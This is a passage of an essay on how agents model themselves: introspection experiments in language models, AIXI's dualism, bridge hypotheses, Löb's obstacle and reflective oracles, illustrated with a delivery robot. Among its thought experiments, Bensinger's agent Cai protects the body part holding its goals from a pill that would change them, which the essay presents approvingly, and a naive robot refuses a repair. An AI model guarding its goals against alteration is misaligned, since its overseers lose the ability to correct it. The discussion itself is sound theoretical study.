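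*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection to a circuit. Some parts of the network respond to the injection and suppress other parts that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely different parts, in later layers. A model trained only to predict text reported an injection in roughly 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there had been one. The ability to tell the difference appeared only after further training, in which a model learns to prefer better answers to worse ones.

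A model that had only learned to continue text claimed to detect injected thoughts but did no better than chance, which suggests that imitation can produce the claim without the ability. Human language still affects whether a model reports what it detects. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

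A model may need little introspection to detect a disturbance in its own activity. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a network's activity while it read one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. They also trained a simple statistical classifier to identify the sentence from the network's activity. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. The classifier was right 37 per cent of the time even on an untrained network with random connections. Early in training it reached 98 per cent, while the model's own answers were still no better than guesses. By the end of this training, the model was right 90 per cent of the time when the disturbance was in the first layer, but only 38 per cent of the time when a disturbance of the same relative strength was in a later layer.

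The disturbance therefore leaves an easily found trace, and the model may have learned to read that trace without being able to inspect the rest of its computation. This model had not gone through preference training, but the result doesn't contradict *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, because Rubin and colleagues asked where a disturbance was, not whether one had occurred.

A system's report about itself can be accurate yet depend on something merely correlated with the state it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this *causal bypass* in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. A delivery robot would do this if it estimated its battery level from the time of day. Its report would usually be right, but wrong on the day the battery failed. Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the state itself during training, so that the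 usual correlations no longer gave the right answer.

### What the evidence supports

All these self-models are simplified, as the feasibility claim predicts. This is only weak support, because nobody tried and failed to build a complete self-model. The engineers chose simple models because simple models were enough for the job. Estimates of the resources an exact simulation would need are much better evidence.

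The evidence for the mind claim is more mixed. People's self-models contain reasons and beliefs, and if Graziano is right, the brain models its own attention because this helps control it. This would be the best evidence among these cases that mental self-descriptions are useful and not just customary. Lindsey's experiment with out-of-place words also suggests that a network can use a record of what it intended. But the robots plan movements and recover from damage without any mental terms, and Wilterson and Graziano's network controls its attention using a position on a grid.

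Training on human language could explain Claude's account of carrying the 1, most statements of uncertainty and descriptions of how an injected thought felt. It can't by itself explain why reports differ between trials with the same text, or how models reported randomly generated weights. Those results are evidence that some models have information about themselves, but not that they need mental terms to express it. Lindsey's question already contained the word "thought", so the model only had to repeat it. Rubin and colleagues' model used a single digit to report a disturbance in its own processing.

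A better test of the mind claim would be to train a model on text without words for beliefs, goals or feelings, then give it tasks that require it to find and correct its own mistaken assumptions. If it developed internal records that worked like beliefs about its beliefs, it could not have copied them from people's descriptions of themselves.

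## What follows for agents that reason about and change themselves

Before the delivery robot accepts a new part or new code, it has to predict whether it will still be able to do its job afterwards and whether it will still be trying to. One well-known theory of ideal agents can't represent these questions, because it doesn't include the agent in the world the agent reasons about.

### An agent outside its world

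AIXI, the ideal agent that Demski and Garrabrant compare to someone playing a video game, has no self-model. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes it as a gold standard for practical AI programs to aim at. AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It chooses each action as follows:

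1. It lists every program that, given AIXI's actions so far, would have output exactly the observations and rewards that AIXI has received. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment.
2. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight, so simple explanations count for more.
3. For every plan up to some final cycle, it works out the total reward under each program and averages the totals by weight. Later actions in a plan can depend on later observations, and AIXI assumes that it will always choose the best one.
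4. It takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens and starts again.

The halting problem prevents any computer from running AIXI, but AIXI's lack of a self-model would remain a problem even with unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a dualist, meaning that it treats its policy, the rule that turns its history into actions, as safe from anything that happens in the environment. But a real robot stores its policy on chips, which can overheat or get wet.

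*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that an agent of this kind can't form the hypothesis that a pill might erase its memories or that an anvil might destroy it. A commenter objected that the agent could represent its destruction as a state of the world in which it can no longer earn rewards.

The commenter is right that AIXI can represent this much, but it would have little reason to believe it. A program that accurately simulates the robot's surroundings receives the robot's actions as input, so the simulated motors are driven by signals from outside the simulated world. If a simulated van crushes the camera, the observations stop, and if it crushes the motors, the robot stops moving. But if it crushes the processor, nothing changes, because the signals don't come from the simulated processor. AIXI would also consider a longer program in which the signals have no effect once the processor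 breaks, but nothing it observed before the accident would favour that program over the shorter one.

Step 3 causes a further problem. Suppose an engineer offers the robot a large reward for letting her erase its route planner. AIXI assumes that it will keep choosing the best action in every later cycle, so it would probably count on both the reward and all its later deliveries, even though its planner would be gone.

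### Linking experiences to hardware

Bensinger's remedy is to give the agent *bridge hypotheses*, which are guesses about which physical states go with which of its experiences. "Experiences" here means the data the agent receives, so the agent needn't be conscious. AIXI in effect has a single fixed bridge, under which it observes whatever the environment outputs.

His example is Cai, an agent that occupies a small patch of tiles in a grid and wants as many tiles as possible to be grey. Cai has a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right. It can notice that its actions depend on its perceptions, which depend on the left-hand tile. If that tile changed, Cai's actions would fit the world less well and there would be fewer grey tiles, so it has a reason to protect the tile. If Cai learns that another part of its body holds its goals, it will avoid a pill that would alter that part. A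 bridge hypothesis can also pair some physical states with no experience, which lets Cai foresee what an anvil would do to it.

The programmers of a dualist agent would have to teach it to avoid each of these dangers separately, but Cai's programmers don't have to list them in advance. Cai also doesn't need a complete self-model. A simplified one that links two levels of description is enough, because Cai only has to know roughly which part of its body does which job.

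Bensinger admits that all this is informal. He considers it an open problem how to state bridge hypotheses precisely, and the agent would also need sensible starting probabilities for them. One commenter doubted that agents need special treatment here, since people start out as intuitive dualists and still learn that drugs and injuries affect how they think. But people can learn this only because they can conceive of it, so a designer has to make sure that the agent's hypotheses include the possibility that physical changes to the agent affect how it thinks.

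### Explaining actions and observations together

Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way to put AIXI into its world. Their *joint AIXI* treats its actions and observations as a single sequence, and each program on its list has to predict the whole sequence. A program gains weight when it correctly predicts what the agent does, so the agent's actions count as evidence about the world.

This can go wrong in a very simple environment. Suppose the agent outputs 0 or 1 in each cycle and the environment returns the same digit as a reward. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the correct reward keeps falling below some fixed value less than 1, however long the sequence runs. Roughly, this happens because joint AIXI also weights programs by how well they predict the actions, so programs that are wrong about the rewards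 can keep gaining weight by predicting the actions well. AIXI avoids this failure because it doesn't try to predict its own actions.

The predictor's probabilities add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to one lets the predictor eventually learn any deterministic environment on AIXI's list, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

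Both results cover the worst possible sequence of actions, and no program can generate the sequences that cause the failure. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in practice. It is also harder to compute than any program on its list, so the list doesn't include an accurate model of joint AIXI itself.

### Choosing between five and ten dollars

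An agent that can predict its own actions may have trouble choosing between them. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the *five-and-ten problem*, in which an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Suppose the agent already knows that it will take the five. To find the probability of getting a given amount if it takes the ten, it would normally divide the probability that it takes the ten and gets that amount by the probability that it takes the ten. Both are zero, so the result is undefined.

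Using proofs instead of probabilities makes the problem worse. One example is an agent that knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". It takes the five if it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise takes the ten.

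This looks harmless, but if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five. The reason is *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic. If a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Here P is the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent's search will find the proof, and because 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the five.
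2. It will then get $5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. It will not take the ten. In logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this, because it knows both programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent's proof that taking the ten is bad succeeds because the agent takes the five. The agent hasn't made a mistake in logic, and it can't correct the result by thinking for longer.

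The proof of Löb's theorem is short. It uses a sentence S, "if S is provable, then P is true", which one can construct in much the same way as a program that prints its own text. If the system can prove S, it can also prove that S is provable, and combining the two gives a proof of P. So if S is provable, P is provable. The system can also prove that if P is provable, P is true. Together these show that if S is provable, P is true. This statement is S itself, so the system has proved S, and P follows.

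The agent falls into this trap because it knows its own program exactly and reasons about its action as it would about any other fact. McDermott's robot avoids this by leaving its action undetermined while it deliberates. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give a probabilistic version of this approach. Their ideal agent forecasts its own actions, but when it plans, it sets those forecasts aside and works out what would follow from each possible action. To avoid dividing by zero, it must always have given every action a probability above zero, a condition they call a *grain of uncertainty*. The agent can meet this condition by including among its hypotheses one in which everything happens at random.

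Suppose the agent thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of taking the ten, and that it would certainly get $10 if it did. The probability of taking the ten and getting $10 is 0.01. Dividing that by the probability of taking the ten, also 0.01, gives 1, so the agent correctly expects $10. But if it thinks it would take the ten only because of a malfunction, and malfunctioning agents tend to drop their money, it will undervalue taking the ten. Demski and Garrabrant still list as an open problem how an agent should reason about an action it can prove it won't take.

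### Trusting a more capable successor

The delivery robot has a different prediction problem when its manufacturer offers it a better route planner. If the robot could work out every route the new planner would choose, it wouldn't need the new planner. In a 2015 report, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this problem *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had written about how hard it is to imagine what minds greater than ours would do. An agent has to judge a more capable successor in general terms. A chess player can be confident that a strong program will beat him even though he can't predict its moves.

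This gives an agent a good reason to use goal-like terms. It can't list what its successor will do, but it may be able to say what the successor will try to achieve. It also needs some reason to think that the successor will reason well, and Löb's theorem makes this surprisingly hard to prove:

1. Suppose that an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.
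2. It can't check every action in advance, so it reasons in general terms. The successor will act only after proving that an action is safe, whatever the axioms prove is true, and so whatever the successor does will be safe.
3. To use this argument, the agent has to prove, for each action, "if the axioms prove that this action is safe, then it is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, whenever it can prove that, it can also prove that the action is safe.
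5. If it could prove this for every action, it could therefore prove that every action is safe, including driving into a canal. No trustworthy set of axioms allows this, so the agent has to give up the general argument.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined a way around this *Löbian obstacle*. An agent with stronger axioms can prove that a weaker set is reliable, so it can trust a successor that uses the weaker set. But that successor can trust only a still weaker one, so each generation can prove less than the last, even though the agents are supposed to be improving themselves.

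The obstacle matters most for designs that depend on proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes an agent that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. If the new code includes a new way of searching for proofs, the machine may have to prove that it can rely on proofs it hasn't yet seen. Demski and Garrabrant point out that similar problems arise for an agent that only learns over time, since its future self is also a kind of successor.

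Löb's theorem is less of a problem for a delivery robot, because the robot can trust a new planner without a proof. It could run the planner on 10,000 past journeys and accept it if the parcels would have arrived sooner. But these tests cover only situations like the ones in the robot's records. A more capable successor is more likely to do things that no earlier robot has done, so the tests are less informative about it.

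### Replacing a memory chip

A repair can raise many of the same questions as an upgrade. Suppose one cell in the robot's memory has stuck at 0, so the robot reads a battery charge of 60 per cent as 28 and often turns back to recharge. A technician offers to replace the chip this evening, which would require switching the robot off for 20 minutes. The chip also holds the robot's ranking of its errands by importance and the routine that checks its memory for errors.

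The first self-model contains only beliefs and goals. The robot believes that its battery is at 28 per cent and wants to deliver its parcels by noon. In this model, beliefs change when the robot observes or infers something, and goals change when it finds a better way to get what it wants. The chip appears only as an object in the world, like a parcel. Replacing it looks like a 20-minute delay with no benefit, so the robot refuses.

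A linked self-model keeps the beliefs and goals but adds where the robot stores them. The belief about the battery is a number at a particular place on the chip, and the ranking of errands is in 64 other cells. The two self-models lead to very different predictions:

| Event | Prediction from beliefs and goals alone | Prediction from the linked self-model |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reads 28 per cent again | The battery is weak and needs replacing | The stored number may be wrong, so a voltmeter should settle it |
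| The technician fits a blank chip | The robot will still want to deliver parcels | The ranking will be gone unless someone copies it |
| The technician copies everything from the old chip | No effect, since copying is not a kind of thinking | The wrong number will be on the new chip until the robot reads the gauge again |
| A copying error puts recharging above every delivery | The robot will notice that its goals have changed | The robot may accept the new ranking, because it has no older one to compare |
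| The robot checks its memory and finds no errors | The memory is sound | The check ran on the faulty chip, so another machine should repeat it |

A description in terms of beliefs and goals predicts the robot's behaviour well as long as its hardware works, but it leaves out faults such as a stuck cell. The most dangerous mistake would be to accept the blank chip without asking for a copy of the ranking. A robot that knew only its beliefs and goals might do this if the technician offered to make four deliveries in exchange for its cooperation, and it would then wake up with no errands it cared about.

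The robot can use the linked self-model to estimate whether the repair would save more time than it loses. Suppose the fault sends the robot home needlessly on one day in four and wastes an hour each time, or 15 minutes a day on average. The repair would then save as much time as it takes within two days. Suppose also that one copy in a thousand damages the ranking, and that a damaged ranking would waste 3,000 minutes before anybody noticed. This risk adds an expected loss of three minutes. The robot should accept the new chip and ask the technician to compare the copied ranking with the manufacturer's record.

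A hardware description alone would not be enough either. The robot could use it to predict that 64 cells were about to go blank, but not to see that this would be a disaster. The robot needs the links to foresee the change and its goals to judge it, but it doesn't need to know about individual atoms. The links are hypotheses, as Bensinger says bridges should be, and they could be wrong if, for example, a technician had moved the ranking to another chip.

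### Ideal agents that predict themselves

The robot's manufacturer can supply much of this self-model, but other agents would have to learn theirs from experience. An agent that starts with a list of hypotheses and updates their probabilities will come to predict accurately if one of them is true, a condition game theorists call a *grain of truth*. But for an agent that predicts itself, the true hypothesis has to include the agent's own behaviour, which depends on its beliefs. Adding a description of that behaviour to the list changes the agent's beliefs and may therefore change its behaviour, which would make the description out of date.

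In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to avoid this circularity. In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions that may be beyond any computer. Their *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?", even if the program consults the same oracle. The difficult case is a version of the contrary agent, a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is more than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly *p*. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed.

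An agent can use such an oracle to reason about worlds that contain agents like itself, because its hypotheses can now include such worlds. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answer, although nobody can tell how close the latest guess is.

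Wyeth and Hutter think that a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle deserves more attention, partly because the oracle makes it easier to approximate than AIXI. They consider its main limitation to be that it assumes unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear to them how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. For example, such an agent would have no use for a faster processor.

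Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues described in 2023, uses self-prediction to avoid planning. It keeps a list of policies it might be following and updates their probabilities as it observes its own actions. To choose an action, it looks only one step ahead and assumes that it will then behave as its self-model predicts. With three possible actions in each cycle, a full planner looking ten cycles ahead has to consider 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of actions, even if each action has only one possible outcome, while Self-AIXI compares just three actions. Each choice slightly improves on its predicted behaviour, and the self-model comes to predict further improvements. Under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's.

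Those assumptions are hard to satisfy. Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy was on its list without showing how to construct such a list. Wyeth and colleagues later constructed one using a reflective oracle. The proof also requires that an unusual action doesn't leave the agent's predicted behaviour much further from optimal, and Meulemans and colleagues found that this condition fails for one natural choice of starting probabilities. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed the condition by having the agent sometimes act at random. They proved that the agent's behaviour then becomes nearly optimal, though the proof still requires a grain of truth.

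Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. If every other robot from its factory began to turn left by mistake, Self-AIXI would not become more confident that it had the same fault. The **embedded agents** of Meulemans and colleagues can draw this inference because each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent. They can therefore treat other robots' behavior as evidence about their own, and vice versa. For the same reason, such an agent can justify cooperating with an exact copy of itself in a game where standard theory recommends betrayal.

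To give these agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues use either a reflective oracle or a new device called the *reflective universal inductor*. The inductor makes predictions by averaging over universes, some of which contain agents that consult the inductor. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent set of predictions exists, but to do so they have to limit how many times an agent can consult the inductor before each action, so it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. All agents that use the inductor also have to start with the same probabilities.

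### Whether the self-model costs less than the agent

None of these constructions gives an agent a self-model that takes less computation to run than the agent itself. Self-AIXI considers fewer plans, but it forecasts its own behaviour by averaging over a list of policies that has to include its own. This averaging uses up the computation it saves on planning. The inductor has to average over every universe in a class that includes all the computable ones.

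Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, comes closest to simplifying what an agent predicts about itself. For each action it could take now, it predicts only its total reward over the next several cycles, rounded to one of a limited number of values. It doesn't predict its actions or surroundings. This is a very coarse description of its future, but the ideal predictor behind it is no easier to compute, since it must also have a grain of truth. Kim and Lee tested a computable approximation, to which their guarantee doesn't automatically apply.

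An agent with unlimited computing power can predict itself accurately and still choose well, without infinite regress or self-contradiction. This does not refute the claim that a system cannot feasibly simulate itself in full physical detail, because that claim is about limited computing resources.

Practical systems do use self-models that need little computation, but without such guarantees. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that searches several moves ahead and trains a neural network to predict which move the search will choose. The prediction takes far less computation than the search, and MuZero uses it to guide the next search. Meulemans and colleagues also suggest that a network trained on records of agents predicting one another could forecast what those agents will do without simulating any of them. Nobody has shown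 that ordinary training makes such forecasts reliable when the future differs from the past. MuZero's network is also a narrow self-model, because it predicts moves and scores but not what would happen if a memory chip failed.
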